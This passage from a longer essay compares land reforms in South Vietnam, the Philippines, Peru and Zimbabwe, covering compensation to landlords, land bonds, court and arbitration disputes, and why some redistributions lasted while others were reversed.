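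Tenancy was most common in the Mekong Delta, the main rice region, where French colonial officials had granted huge estates to settlers and Vietnamese allies. In a 1960–61 census, 23 percent of the delta's farm families owned all the land they worked and 44 percent rented all of it. Prosterman (1970), an American law professor who campaigned for the second reform, reports in *Land-to-the-Tiller in South Vietnam* that rents in the delta averaged 34 percent of the crop. In the central lowlands, farms were much smaller, and many landlords were hardly richer than their tenants.

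The Viet Minh, the communist-led movement that fought French rule until 1954, had already redistributed land in much of the south. A 1967–68 survey found that more than 80 percent of absentee landlords had lost some land this way, according to *Progress And Problems Of U.S. Assistance For Land Reform In Vietnam*, a 1973 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

### Paying for land the Viet Minh had given away

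Ngo Dinh Diem, who led South Vietnam from 1954 to 1963, began with rents. A decree of January 1955 set them at 15 to 25 percent of the crop and required written contracts. This helped tenants who were paying half their crop. But many others had paid nothing since the Viet Minh told them the land was theirs, and signing a contract meant accepting that the landlord still owned it. According to Wurfel's *Agrarian Reform in the Republic of Vietnam* (1957), Wolf Ladejinsky, who had come to Saigon after advising on Japan's reform, found tenants more hostile to the programme than landlords were. The minister in charge was slow to sign contracts with his own tenants. He owned more than 15,000 hectares (Gawthorpe, *Modernization, Agricultural Economics, and U.S. Policy towards Land Reform in South Vietnam*, 2021).

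In October 1956 Diem issued Ordinance 57, which let a landlord keep 100 hectares, enough for about 55 average delta households. He could go on renting out 70 of them and keep up to 15 more to pay for ancestor worship. In central Vietnam only about a dozen people owned more than 100 hectares. The state bought the excess and sold it to the tenants, who had six years to pay. *'Before It Is Too Late'* (Conrad, 2014) shows that Ladejinsky had proposed a limit of 50 or 75 hectares and ten years for payment. Diem objected that a strict limit would "eliminate my middle class".

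Six years was too short for most farmers to pay for their land. If the price was 2.5 times the yearly yield, as in 1970, equal payments would have taken 42 percent of the crop each year, more than the average rent, compared with 25 percent over ten years. Cao (2019), in *Land Reform and Agricultural Development, 1968–1975*, recalls that the delinquency rate was close to 90 percent by the time he took charge of land reform in the late 1960s.

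Taiwan had spent more than a year listing each owner's plots before it enforced its ceiling, but South Vietnam relied on landlords to report their own holdings. Landlords had over two years to prove that they had transferred land before the ordinance. Local officials often rented out the land the state acquired instead of selling it, and the government became the country's largest landowner. By 1968 it had acquired 683,000 hectares, including 230,000 from French owners, but had distributed only 276,000, according to GAO.

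About one tenant family in ten received land. Ladejinsky (1964) wrote in *Agrarian Reform in Asia* that South Vietnam had carried out its reform "in its essentials" before civil war engulfed it, a generous description of a law he had privately criticised.

The war made matters worse. Landlords' agents often came along to demand back rent when government soldiers retook a village from the Viet Cong, the southern communist insurgents. Gawthorpe describes agents taking pots, chickens and pictures of ancestors from families who refused to pay. Critics called this practice "negative land reform".

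### The law of 1970

Nguyen Van Thieu, president from 1967, stopped the returning landlords before he redistributed land. In November 1968 his government forbade soldiers and officials to reinstall landlords or help them collect rent in newly retaken villages. In April 1969 it extended a ban on evictions nationwide. It also considered a plan for voluntary land sales, but Thieu scrapped it and submitted a law that Cao had designed to make sales compulsory.

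Some legislators objected to giving land away and to confirming farmers' ownership of land that the Communists had distributed. Cao replied that the government could hardly charge for land when its enemy was offering it for free. Thieu signed the law on 26 March 1970.

| | Ordinance 57 (1956) | Land-to-the-Tiller law (1970) |
|---|---|---|
| Land an owner could keep | 100 ha, plus 15 ha for ancestor worship | 15 ha if he farmed it himself, plus 5 ha for ancestor worship |
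| Charge to the farmer | Full price over six years | None |
| Payment to the landlord | 10% cash, 90% in 12-year bonds at 3% interest | 20% cash, 80% in eight-year bonds at 10% interest |
| Limits on the new owner | No renting out for 10 years | No transfer for 15 years |

A family could receive up to three hectares in the delta or one in central Vietnam. Because the law took nearly all rented rice land, officials mainly had to establish who was farming each plot, not how much land its owner held elsewhere. This made the law much easier to carry out, since about three in eight villages had lost their land records.

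A tenant applied to a committee in his village. The village land registrar identified the plot, often using aerial photographs, and estimated its yield. The committee then posted a list of proposed transfers for seven days so that landlords and tenants could object. Provincial officials checked the list, and a computer printed the tenant's title and the landlord's cheque and bonds. Cao estimates that the photographs made the work at least 20 times faster than using the old land register, which officials had not updated since the 1930s.

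By 26 March 1973 the government had issued titles for 1,007,217 hectares to about 650,000 farmers. But some landlords bribed or persuaded village officials to reclassify rented fields as worship land, and some officials abused their position by charging farmers for taking their applications.

The law worked much less well in central Vietnam, where many village officials owned land themselves and opposed it. In one region, 235 of 295 villages had no land register. Tenants who farmed more than one hectare risked losing the excess if they applied. In the delta, most large landlords had fled to the cities. A survey of 697 village officials and hamlet chiefs there in 1969–70 found that only 10 percent were landowners who did not farm their own land, while 29 percent were tenants.

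### What landlords received

The state set the price at 2.5 times the average yearly yield of 1965–69, or about $282 a hectare. The original bill protected the bonds against inflation, but the legislature removed that protection and instead raised the interest rate to 10 percent, which was too little to make up for the loss. The exchange rate that GAO used rose from 325 piastres to the dollar for 1971 to 475 in 1973, which suggests inflation of about 20 percent a year.

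Payment was also slow. By mid-1973 the government had settled claims for just over half of the distributed land, according to the CIA's *Land Reform in Southeast Asia* (1973). Owners received an extra 10 percent a year while they waited.

The table estimates the effective compensation rate at a market interest rate of 30 percent, assuming that the state repaid an equal part of each bond every year and paid the extra 10 percent on the whole price. Because land prices are uncertain, the table values the land by its rent. At a real interest rate of 10 percent, land is worth 3.4 yields at the average delta rent of 34 percent of the yield, and 2.5 yields at the legal maximum of 25 percent.

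| Case | Land worth 3.4 yields | Land worth 2.5 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Settled in 1970, all instalments paid | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Settled in 1972, all instalments paid | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Settled in 1972, instalments paid only in 1973 and 1974 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The last row is the most realistic, because the state that owed the money ceased to exist in April 1975. A rate of about 0.2 to 0.3 is close to the estimate for Taiwan. But these figures assume that the landlord was still collecting rent. Many absentee owners had collected none for years, so even a partly paid bond may have been worth more to them than the land. In a 1967 survey, three-quarters of absentee landlords in the delta said they would not oppose redistribution if adequately compensated.

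### What American support added

The United States spent about $5 million on land reform in South Vietnam between 1955 and 1960, then nothing until 1966. It promised $40 million for the 1970 law, mostly to pay for imports that would limit the inflation caused by cash payments to landlords. Cao contrasts this with the more than $200 million his own government spent. But GAO estimated that American aid paid for about 55 percent of South Vietnam's budget, so it indirectly covered much of that sum.

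Historians disagree about how much the Americans wanted the reform. Conrad argues that American officials favoured redistribution from the start and that Diem weakened their plan. He traces the second law partly to two members of Congress, John Moss and Ogden Reid, who complained in 1967 that the Viet Cong were winning farmers over with land. Gawthorpe replies that such advocates were a minority. Most American officials thought the government depended on landlords' support, and in 1966–67 they rejected redistribution proposals from Prosterman and from two American officials.

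Gawthorpe makes the better case about the decision itself. Ambassador Ellsworth Bunker told President Nixon that the idea "did not come from us". Conrad suspects that people involved overstated the Vietnamese role because the reform had to look home-grown, but Bunker had less reason to do so when writing to his own president.

The Americans contributed more to carrying out the law. Their advisers drafted rules that the ministry issued almost unchanged, ran the computer that printed the land titles, and delivered thousands of them to the provinces. They had less success with a separate programme for the Montagnards, the minority peoples of the highlands, and few Vietnamese officials cared about that programme. One hamlet of 165 families was entitled to 1,650 hectares but received 306. GAO found that little happened when the Americans stayed out, but that Vietnamese officials might resign if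 the Americans interfered too much. Foreign money and staff could speed up a transfer that the government wanted, but could not replace the support of Vietnamese officials.

### Tenancy, harvests and loyalty

The CIA exaggerated when it reported in November 1973 that tenancy had fallen from about 60 percent of rice and secondary crop land to virtually zero. In March 1973 the government still had about 350,000 hectares of tenanted land to distribute, and Cao's total of 1.1 million hectares by the end of the year implies that some 250,000 remained, which would be about 8 percent of the country's cultivated land.

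The evidence that the reform raised output is weak. Landesa, the land-rights organisation that Prosterman founded, credits the reform with raising rice production by 30 percent. Cao also reports a 30 percent rise, but in the value of all farm output between 1968 and 1971. That period began with the heavy fighting of the Tet Offensive and was more than half over before the government issued the first titles under the new law. Farmers were also planting new high-yield rice. The CIA found no significant change in rice production, and thought security had probably mattered more than landownership.

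The reform probably won the government some support. A preliminary 1972 study, based partly on interviews with 898 farm families, concluded that the reform had hurt the Communists politically, although farmers credited it with more changes than it had caused. The CIA noted that land reform was no longer a major theme of Viet Cong propaganda.

Landesa's claim that the reform cut Viet Cong recruitment in the south by 80 percent is harder to accept. By Prosterman's own figures, recruitment had already fallen from about 7,000 a month to 3,500 by late 1969, before the law existed. He attributed the drop partly to the loss of experienced organisers in the Tet Offensive and partly to Thieu's early land measures.

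### Whether an earlier reform could have changed the war

Prosterman blamed Diem for missing the chance to compete with the Communists over land. He reports that a common Viet Cong appeal to recruits was "the movement has given you land, give us your son". Supporters of redistribution estimated that it would cost the United States only as much as six days of fighting.

American sceptics thought farmers cared more about safety than about land. A study that the US embassy commissioned from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that the government had more control where landownership was more unequal. This is poor evidence that inequality helped the government, because the Viet Cong broke up large holdings wherever they took over. In 1967 interviews, Delta tenants named land ownership as a crucial concern five times as often as physical security, although the interviewers worked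 only in relatively safe villages.

Diem might not have been able to pass a law like the 1970 one even if he had wanted to. Gawthorpe argues that the second reform was possible because years of war had driven landlords out of the villages and army officers had taken over much of their power. In 1956 many of Diem's own officials were landlords. But he could have left farmers on the land the Viet Minh had given them, which would have required hardly any administration. According to one history that Conrad cites, the Communists later complained that even Diem's limited redistribution had made it harder for them to win over farmers.

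An earlier reform would therefore probably have left the Viet Cong with fewer recruits in the early 1960s, but it is much less certain that reform would have changed the outcome of the war. Land titles in the Mekong Delta gave North Vietnamese soldiers no reason to stop fighting. Those soldiers made up perhaps 70 percent of the Communists' main combat units by 1969, and the North's regular army won the war in 1975.

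### The land after 1975

The Communist government began collectivising southern farms in the late 1970s, and the 1980 constitution made all land state property. These changes reversed the second reform, as China's had been reversed. Many southern farmers resisted collective farming, and in 1988 the party made households the basic unit of farming again. Families later received long-term rights to use their land, though not to own it.

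Landesa says the success of the southern reform was a major reason for this change. Hanoi also had evidence from the North, where co-operatives let their members keep small private plots. According to the CIA, by 1973 these plots covered about 5 percent of co-operative land but provided 40 percent of farmers' income.

### The Philippines

The Philippines had American support for much longer than South Vietnam, but its landowners kept more of their power. Jolly argues in *Land Reform in the Philippines and Taiwan* that reform under American rule, from 1898 to 1941, failed partly because the Americans depended on the landowning elite to govern. After independence in 1946, landowning families remained powerful in Congress, and a 1963 land reform code achieved little because of its loopholes. In 1972 President Ferdinand Marcos, ruling by martial law, decreed the transfer of rice and corn land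 to about a million families by 1975. A year later only 540,000 of the planned two million hectares were available, and many of the smaller landowners he still had to confront were civil servants and army officers. A 1988 law extended the programme to nearly all farmland and let owners keep five hectares, plus three for each qualifying child. In 2023 the government cancelled many recipients' debts for their land, but the programme remains unfinished more than 50 years after Marcos's decree.

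## Peru and Zimbabwe leave owners unpaid

South Vietnam's land bonds became worthless when the state ceased to exist. In Peru and Zimbabwe the state survived, and owners still had claims against it. Peru's military government took about 9 million hectares after 1969 and paid with bonds that inflation made nearly worthless. Holders were still disputing the bonds' value in 2026. Zimbabwe drove about 4,000 commercial farmers off their land from 2000 onwards. In 2020 it agreed to pay them US$3.5 billion for buildings and other improvements, but by September 2026 it had paid only about half a billion, nearly all in new bonds.

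### Peru's generals take the estates

General Juan Velasco Alvarado seized power in October 1968 and announced the reform on 24 June 1969. An earlier law, passed under the elected president Fernando Belaúnde, had transferred little land. Velasco's Decree Law 17716 limited holdings of irrigated land on the coast to 150 hectares and set lower limits in the highlands. Officials and soldiers occupied the large sugar estates within days. By 1979 the state had given land to about 370,000 families, mostly as members of cooperatives.

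Peru's government based its price for land largely on the values owners had declared for tax in 1968, before the reform, as in Guatemala. Owners received a small part of the price in cash and the rest in bonds that ran for 20 to 30 years and paid 4, 5 or 6 percent interest. They could invest the bonds at face value in approved industrial projects if they matched them with cash, but few did.

Foreign owners did better than Peruvian owners, who had no foreign government to bargain for them. In 1974 Peru paid the US government $76 million to settle the claims of several American companies, including W. R. Grace, which had lost its sugar estates.

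The table follows a 25-year bond with a face value of 100 soles, issued in 1973 at 5 percent interest. It assumes that the state repaid an equal part of the principal every year.

| Year | Payment (soles) | Price level (1973 = 1) | Value in 1973 soles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 7.7 |
| 1979 | 8.0 | 7 | 1.1 |
| 1984 | 7.0 | 140 | 0.05 |
| 1989 | 6.0 | 330,000 | 0.00002 |

At a real interest rate of 5 percent, the payments were worth about 23 soles in total in 1973. Nearly all of that value came from the first six years. Three-quarters of the principal was still outstanding in 1980, and inflation over the next decade made it nearly worthless. A 20-year bond issued in 1970 at 6 percent was worth more, about 43 percent of face value, because more of its payments came before prices rose sharply. If the declared values were half of what the land would have sold for, the effective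 compensation rate was between 0.1 and 0.2. That is about what many South Korean landlords received and more than most Japanese landlords did.

### What became of the cooperatives

Velasco's government kept the large estates whole because it thought dividing them would waste their machinery and irrigation. On the coast, each estate's permanent workers became members of a production cooperative. In the highlands, former estate workers and neighbouring peasant communities shared the profits of large livestock enterprises. Seasonal labourers usually got nothing, and many communities had wanted the pastures themselves rather than a share of the profits.

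Members had reason to vote for higher wages instead of new equipment, and many cooperatives fell into debt. After civilian rule returned in 1980, a new law let them divide their land, and most coastal cooperatives had split into family farms by the end of the decade. Communities occupied the pastures of several highland enterprises, and the Maoist rebels of Shining Path destroyed others. The sugar cooperatives stayed intact longer, but the government turned them into companies in the 1990s, and private investors later bought control of most.

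The old owners did not return. After 25 years, many families who had divided a cooperative still held their land, but the sugar workers were about to lose control of their estates to new owners. Recipients were supposed to buy the land in instalments, but the military government cancelled their debt in 1979. The cost of the landlords' bonds, which farmers' payments had covered in Taiwan, then fell on Peru's ordinary budget.

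### The courts revive the bonds

Peru replaced the sol de oro, the currency of the bonds, in 1985 and replaced its successor in 1991. Together, the two changes removed nine zeros from the currency. The heirs of one landowner, Burga Olazábal, held 17 bonds from February 1973. The unpaid balance of 1,081,320 soles de oro was worth about $28,000 at the 1973 exchange rate, but it converted to a tenth of a céntimo in the new currency.

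A 1996 law would have let the state settle the debt at face value. Peru's Constitutional Tribunal struck it down on 15 March 2001 (Gramercy, *Third Amended Notice of Arbitration and Statement of Claim*, 2018). The Tribunal's *Sentencia 11/2026* (2026) recounts the reasoning behind the 2001 ruling. The constitution of the time allowed the state to pay in bonds, but handing over a bond did not discharge the debt. The state had to pay what the bonds had originally been worth.

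The 2001 ruling did not say how to calculate that sum. In July 2013 the judges ruled that the government should convert the unpaid principal into dollars and add interest at the rate on US Treasury bonds. They refused to revalue the land, so the low official prices stood. They also rejected other ways of updating the debt because these would have made it impossible to pay. They argued that hyperinflation had impoverished the whole population, so fairness to bondholders had to take account of everyone else's losses.

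The ruling called for a "parity" exchange rate, at which the two currencies have the same purchasing power, because the official rate had not reflected the market. The finance ministry used this rate to convert soles into dollars, but not to convert the dollars back. Suppose the parity rate is 100 soles to the dollar and the market rate is 40. A debt of 1,000 soles becomes $10 at the parity rate. Converted back at the market rate, the $10 becomes 400 soles, and the bondholder has lost 60 percent. If the ministry had used the same rate both ways, any error in that rate would have cancelled out.

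The conversion date reduced the bonds' value even more. For the Burga bonds, the formula used the exchange rate from 1990, after most of the hyperinflation, instead of the 1973 rate. The family's expert put the parity rate at almost 23 million soles to the dollar, which makes the entire balance worth about five cents. He reported the updated value as $0.00, and in December 2024 the regional court's accountants also arrived at zero.

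### Gramercy's claim

Many holders had given up by then and sold. Between 2006 and 2008, the American investment firm Gramercy bought 9,656 bonds from Peruvians for $33.2 million, according to Global Arbitration News. ICSID's *Award* records that Gramercy brought a claim in 2016 under the US-Peru trade agreement, which had entered into force in 2009, after the purchases. That timing did not defeat the claim because Gramercy was challenging Peru's treatment of the bonds since 2013, not the taking of the land.

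In December 2022 a majority of the arbitrators ruled for Gramercy. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Change of Trend* (2023) explains that they found a breach of the minimum standard of treatment the agreement guarantees investors. They considered both the one-way use of the parity rate and the period from which the ministry had calculated it to be arbitrary. Having no other explanation, they concluded that the ministry had designed the formulas to keep payments low.

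| | Total | Per bond |
|---|---|---|
| Price Gramercy paid, 2006–2008 | $33.2 million | $3,400 |
| Value under Peru's 2014 decrees | $861,000 | $89 |
| Gramercy's claim | $1.8 billion | $186,000 |
| Award including costs, 2022 | about $100 million | $10,400 |
| Settlement, 2024 | $85 million | $8,800 |

The figure for the decrees is from a Gramercy statement, and *Gramercy Awarded $100M Of $1.8B Peru Land Bond Claim* (Hanson, 2022) gives the size of the claim. Peru paid the first $45 million of the settlement in November 2024 and agreed to pay the rest in stages. Gramercy returned the bonds. The firm received about two and a half times what it had paid some 17 years earlier, a return of less than 6 percent a year before legal costs. The families who had sold their bonds to Gramercy got $3,400 a bond and no share of the award.

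### A new formula in 2026

The Constitutional Tribunal decided the Burga heirs' case on 1 December 2025. The judges agreed with most of the arbitrators' criticism and went further in the bondholders' favour. They required the state to convert every bond at the exchange rate of the month of issue and to pay the bond's own interest of 4 to 6 percent on top of the Treasury rate. Holders could choose between cash, new government bonds and state land, with no cap on the cash. The Tribunal's *Informativo Constitucional* (2026) reported in January that the ministry had 60 days to issue a new method.

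The ministry asked for more time, a request still on the court's list in August (Tribunal Constitucional (2026)). By then the government had already published its decree, on 14 July, in the official gazette, El Peruano (2026). For a bond whose owner never cashed a coupon, the formula is:

value today = (face value / parity rate at issue) × Π(1 + rₜ) × exchange rate today

Here rₜ is the yield on one-year US Treasury securities in year t, and Π means that the yields are compounded from the date of issue. In early 1973, a dollar cost 38.70 soles. If the parity rate was the same, a bond of 387,000 soles issued then was worth $10,000, and compounding multiplies that by about 12, to roughly $120,000. The ministry deducts any coupons the owner cashed, each at its dollar value when paid plus interest since then, and treats missing coupons as paid.

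The decree departs from the ruling by leaving the bond's own interest out of both its formulas. On a 5 percent bond in default since 1991, even simple interest would by now come to 175 percent of the unpaid principal. The decree also departs from the ruling by limiting cash to 100,000 soles a year for up to eight years, although larger payments are possible by special agreement.

Mario Seoane, who advises the bondholders' association, welcomed the new payment options but wanted the judges to check the formulas. Correo's *Ejecutivo publicó nueva metodología que actualizará fórmula para pagar bonos* (2026) reports his fear that the review could take another ten years if it is left to the ministry. According to GDA's *El gobierno fija dos nuevas fórmulas para el pago a bonistas* (2026), the association puts the total debt at about 3 billion soles (somewhat under $1 billion).

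Peru could afford that sum. On 9 November 2026 it sold $4.5 billion of dollar bonds, its largest dollar bond issue, and investors offered more than $21 billion (Gestión's *Perú realiza la emisión de bonos en dólares más grande* (2026)). The IMF's *Peru* (2026) also describes the country as borrowing on favourable terms. The old bonds led to an arbitration and years of litigation, but there is little sign that they still make new lenders wary. Lenders seem to have treated them as a past dispute, perhaps because Peru was paying its newer debts.

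### Zimbabwe buys from willing sellers

When Zimbabwe became independent from Britain in 1980, about 6,000 white farmers owned nearly 40 percent of the country's land, including most of the best soil. About 700,000 black families farmed a similar area of generally poorer land. Colonial governments had created this division by law and force. The independence settlement, negotiated at Lancaster House in London, protected white farmers for ten years. In practice, the state could acquire land only from owners who wanted to sell, and it had to pay full price.

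In 1982 Zimbabwe's government planned to resettle 162,000 families, but by 1990 it had resettled about 52,000. Owners decided which farms came up for sale, and many offered poor or scattered land. Britain paid half the cost of approved purchases, so Zimbabwe had to fund the other half from a budget that also covered new schools and clinics. Resettlement slowed further in the 1990s, even though a 1992 law allowed compulsory purchase.

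Britain contributed a total of about £44 million. Zimbabwean leaders said the British and Americans had promised far more at Lancaster House, though the written agreement included no such sum. British officials complained that some of the land had gone to ministers and their friends. In November 1997 Clare Short, the British minister for international development, wrote that her government accepted no special responsibility for the cost of buying land. President Robert Mugabe's government saw the farms as stolen property, so it took this to mean that Britain was refusing to pay for its own theft. Short's government rejected Mugabe's terms but was willing to fund land reform that reduced poverty.

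### The occupations

In February 2000 Zimbabwean voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the state take farms without paying for the land. Within days, veterans of the independence war led groups onto white-owned farms. The police seldom intervened, and the government soon legalized the occupations through its "fast-track" land reform. It also amended the constitution to say that Britain owed the compensation for land and that Zimbabwe would pay only for improvements such as buildings, dams and fencing.

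Attackers killed about a dozen white farmers in the early years and many more black farm workers and opposition supporters. Perhaps 200,000 farm workers lost their jobs, and most received no land. A 2005 amendment transferred the listed farms to the state and barred owners from challenging the seizures in court. In 2008 a regional tribunal ruled that the reform discriminated against white farmers. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and the region's governments later suspended the tribunal.

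Roughly 150,000 families received small A1 farms, and about 20,000 people, many of them officials, officers and others with political connections, received larger A2 farms. Recipients got permits or leases that the state could cancel instead of title deeds. Banks had accepted the old deeds as security for loans but would not lend against the permits or leases.

Tobacco production, the main source of exports among crops, fell from about 237 million kilograms in 2000 to 49 million in 2008, and the maize harvest fell from around 2 million tonnes to about half a million. Droughts in several of these years also contributed to the decline, as did the government's printing of money, which led to one of the worst hyperinflations on record. But tobacco had come mainly from the large farms, and its collapse is hard to explain without their loss.

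### Small farms after the seizures

Ian Scoones and colleagues challenged the view that land reform had brought general ruin in *Zimbabwe's Land Reform: Myths and Realities* (2010). They followed about 400 households on redistributed land in the southern province of Masvingo. Most of the settlers were ordinary people, not political allies of the government, and roughly half were doing well enough to buy cattle and tools and build houses on their farms. The researchers found better results on the small A1 farms than on the A2 farms, which needed more capital.

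Critics replied that Masvingo was a poor test. It is dry, and much of the land had been cattle ranches, so a family growing maize there could easily produce more per hectare than the rancher had. The greatest losses were in the north, where large farms had used irrigation, machinery and bank credit. A study of households on the land also provides little evidence about the workers driven off it.

Later tobacco harvests support part of each argument. By 2019 output had passed its 2000 level, and small farmers grew most of the crop. In place of bank loans, merchants supplied seed and fertiliser on credit and took repayment from the harvest. Small farms could therefore replace large ones in a demanding export crop, so the claim that black small farmers could not use the land is wrong. But the recovery took almost two decades, and most crops have no merchant willing to lend on such terms, so it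 is also wrong to suggest that the way the government took the land did little harm.

### The agreement of 2020

A coup removed Mugabe in November 2017. On 29 July 2020 his successor, Emmerson Mnangagwa, signed an agreement to pay the former farmers $3.5 billion, an average of about $875,000 each, for improvements to the land, but not for the land itself. The government was to pay half within a year and the rest within five years, and hoped to borrow the money abroad.

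No lender came forward. In June 2021 a state-linked mining company paid the farmers $1 million, while the government asked for more time (Rukuni 2021, *Zimbabwe starts paying white farmers*). The government then changed the terms to about 1 percent in cash and the rest in dollar bonds that pay 2 percent interest and mature in two to ten years.

The Zimbabwean's *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (2026) puts total payments at about $508 million, including $12.6 million in cash. A government spokesman put the total at $521 million (ABC Color's *Zimbabue pagó cerca de 521 millones de dólares a granjeros blancos* (2026)). The difference nearly equals the cash payments, so the lower figure may count only the bonds. The cash is less than half a percent of the sum agreed.

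Most of the farmers have received nothing, and those who took the bonds got much less than face value. If equal amounts mature in each year from the second to the tenth, and investors demand 15 percent a year to hold Zimbabwean debt, the bonds are worth about 53 percent of face value. If the land was worth as much as the improvements, that is 27 percent of what a farmer lost. Discounting for a 25-year wait at 5 percent a year reduces that to about 8 percent.

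Farms that belonged to foreigners from countries with investment treaties fall under a separate scheme. By August 2026 Zimbabwe had paid $40 million for 93 of these farms and still owed $70.5 million, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Pays U.S.$40m in Compensation to BIPPA-Protected Former White Farmers* (2026). As in Peru, owners backed by a foreign treaty did better than the others. They had received 36 percent of what the state owed them, while the others had received about 15 percent, mostly in bonds.

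Zimbabwe's government has a practical reason to pay. It is trying to regain access to international capital markets, as New Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe’s payments to former white farmers reach $508million* (2026) reports, and compensation is part of its talks with foreign creditors. Besides seizing the land, Zimbabwe made borrowing harder when it stopped repaying the World Bank and other lenders around 2000. But it cannot settle with those lenders' governments while it ignores the farmers, so land claims affect its credit much more than they affect Peru's.

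Some white farmers have returned without regaining title to their land. The Zimbabwean reports that about 400 now farm through joint ventures with black landholders, and that another 400 never left but gave up part of their land. The redistribution has therefore lasted 25 years, although the state still owns most of the land and some recipients earn part of their living by letting others farm it.

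### Why East Asia's landlords had fewer claims

Low compensation alone does not explain why these disputes lasted. Most Japanese landlords did worse than Peru's, yet Japan settled the matter with a modest further payment in 1965.

The main difference is that the East Asian governments finished paying. Japan completed its payments, and its Supreme Court upheld the price. South Korea paid late but had cleared nearly all of its bonds by 1963. Landlords in either country could complain that they had received too little, but they no longer held unpaid government bonds. Peru stopped paying its bonds before they were cleared. Zimbabwe committed in its constitution to compensate owners for improvements to their land, then paid almost none of that compensation for 20 years.

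Peru's delay in paying made this worse. South Korea and Taiwan settled their debts under authoritarian governments that few landlords dared to sue. Peru's bonds were still unpaid in 2001, when an independent court considered them under a newer constitution that required payment in cash at fair value. By then, holders could also sell their bonds to foreign investors with access to international arbitration, an option Japanese landlords did not have in 1950.

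Economic growth probably helped too. A former landlord's children in Tokyo or Seoul could earn far more in industry than the family had ever collected in rent, whereas the economies of Peru and Zimbabwe collapsed after their reforms. But growth cannot be the whole explanation, because Peru's economy grew quickly after 2000 and its bondholders pressed their claims harder than before. They held a debt that a court would enforce, and the state could now afford to pay it.

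## Why some reforms lasted and others did not

A generation after the reforms, farmers in Ireland, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan still held their land, but farmers in Guatemala, China and South Vietnam had lost either the land or their legal ownership of it. The table compares all ten cases, with separate rows for South Vietnam's two reforms. The entries on state capacity and on rulers' ties to landowners are judgements, and the death figures exclude deaths in wars fought at the same time.

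| Reform | Effective compensation rate | External pressure | State capacity | Rulers' ties to owners | Limits on resale | Deaths | Holder a generation later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1903 | Slightly above 1 | None | High | Strong | Light | Few if any | Farmers |
| Japan, farmland | About 0.05 | US occupation ordered it | High | Weak | Official permission needed | Few if any | Farmers |
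| South Korea | 0.1–0.3 | US land sale, rival reform in the North | Medium | Moderate | Ban until paid for, often ignored | Few if any | Farmers |
| Taiwan | About 0.3 | US aid, Communist rival | High | Weak | Ban until paid for, then limited uses | Few if any | Farmers |
| Japan, company shares | 0.2–0.5 | US occupation ordered it, then relaxed it | High | Weak | None after first sale | Few if any | Mostly banks and companies |
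| Peru | 0.1–0.2 | US claims for American firms | Medium | Weak | Cooperatives held most land | Few | Families, investors in sugar |
| Zimbabwe | Below 0.1 for most | British aid with conditions, later creditors | Low | Weak by 2000 | State can cancel permits | About a dozen white farmers, many more black workers and opposition supporters | Recipients, on state land |
| South Vietnam, 1956 | No good estimate | US aid | Low | Strong | No renting out for 10 years | Few if any | State |
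| South Vietnam, 1970 | 0.2–0.3 | US aid, then conquest by the North | Medium | Weaker | No transfer for 15 years | Few if any | Families, with use rights only |
| Guatemala | Perhaps 0.15 | US-backed coup ended it | Medium | Weak | Many plots for lifetime use only | Few | Former owners |
| China | 0 | Korean War made it more violent | High | None | None on paper | 200,000 to 2 million | Collective farms |

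### Compensation

The level of compensation explains little of this pattern. In the farmland reforms that lasted, landlords received from about 5% of their land's value in Japan to slightly over 100% in Ireland. In those later reversed, they received from nothing to about 30%. South Vietnam's 1970 law paid landlords about as well as Taiwan's did, but the reform was reversed after the North Vietnamese army took over the country.

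The rate of compensation depended largely on how much power the owners had, and Irish landlords had far more than those in occupied Japan. Because compensation partly reflects the owners' power, its own effect on whether a reform lasted is hard to isolate.

Disputes with former owners lasted longest where the state did not pay what it owed them, as in Peru. Even there, the default never threatened the families on the land, because only the state owed the money. Guatemala comes closest to a case in which low compensation led to farmers losing their land, since it gave the United States a grievance. But Bolivia compensated former owners on similar terms and kept American support.

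### External pressure

Outside force can decide whether a land reform begins and whether it survives. The United States ordered reform in Japan and overthrew the government responsible for it in Guatemala. But a reform does not always need a permanent foreign protector. After the occupation of Japan ended in 1952, the new owners kept their land because all the main parties had supported the reform and about half the households in the average village had gained from it.

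Foreign support achieved much less where the local government was reluctant. *The greatest good for the greatest number*, a history of American land policy in Asia from 1945 to 1969, finds that American reformers used largely the same methods in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and South Vietnam, with varying success. If so, the different results must come mainly from differences between the countries. Chiang and colleagues point to the landlords' political connections, which were strong in South Vietnam, the Philippines and India but weak in Taiwan.

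South Vietnam's two reforms support this explanation. The second came after the war had driven most large landlords out of the Mekong Delta's villages, and it transferred more than three times as much land as the first in about a quarter of the time. American spending on the reform had also risen, so this comparison alone cannot show how much the landlords' departure mattered. But in central Vietnam, where many village officials still owned land, the second reform worked badly despite the same American support.

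### State capacity

Taiwan and Zimbabwe both inherited land records from colonial governments, so records alone cannot explain why Taiwan's transfer was more orderly. Taiwan's officials reorganised the records before the legislature passed the reform law. Zimbabwe's government legalised occupations that had already begun, had no money to compensate the owners, and gave the settlers permits and leases it could cancel.

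Low state capacity explains why Zimbabwe did not pay compensation, but it does not fully explain why the settlers lack secure rights. That was partly a choice. A government that can cancel a farmer's permit has power over him that it would lose by giving him a deed.

A strong state can transfer land quickly, but it can also undo the transfer quickly, as China's did. Japan's state was strong too, but its farmers could vote against a government that threatened their land. Elections were not essential, however, since Taiwan's farmers kept their fields under martial law, when they had little such protection. The Kuomintang's defeat on the mainland had given it a strong reason not to alienate farmers again.

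### Autocracies and landowners

From 1951 to 1990, Latin American autocracies expropriated private land equal to an average of 1.9 percent of a country's cultivable land each year, compared with 0.9 percent under democracies. These figures come from *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, an early working paper by the political scientist Michael Albertus that covers 19 governments. They contradict a common theory in political science that democracy threatens the rich because poor voters outnumber them and can vote to take their property.

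He also used a logit model to estimate the chance that a government would begin an "extreme" redistribution, meaning one that took at least 3 percent of cultivable land in a single year. The model controlled for factors such as income, population and civil war. With those factors at typical values, an autocracy had a 24 percent chance of starting an extreme redistribution within five years, compared with 6 percent for a democracy. Of the 15 countries that had both kinds of government, four expropriated significantly more under autocracy and none expropriated significantly more under democracy.

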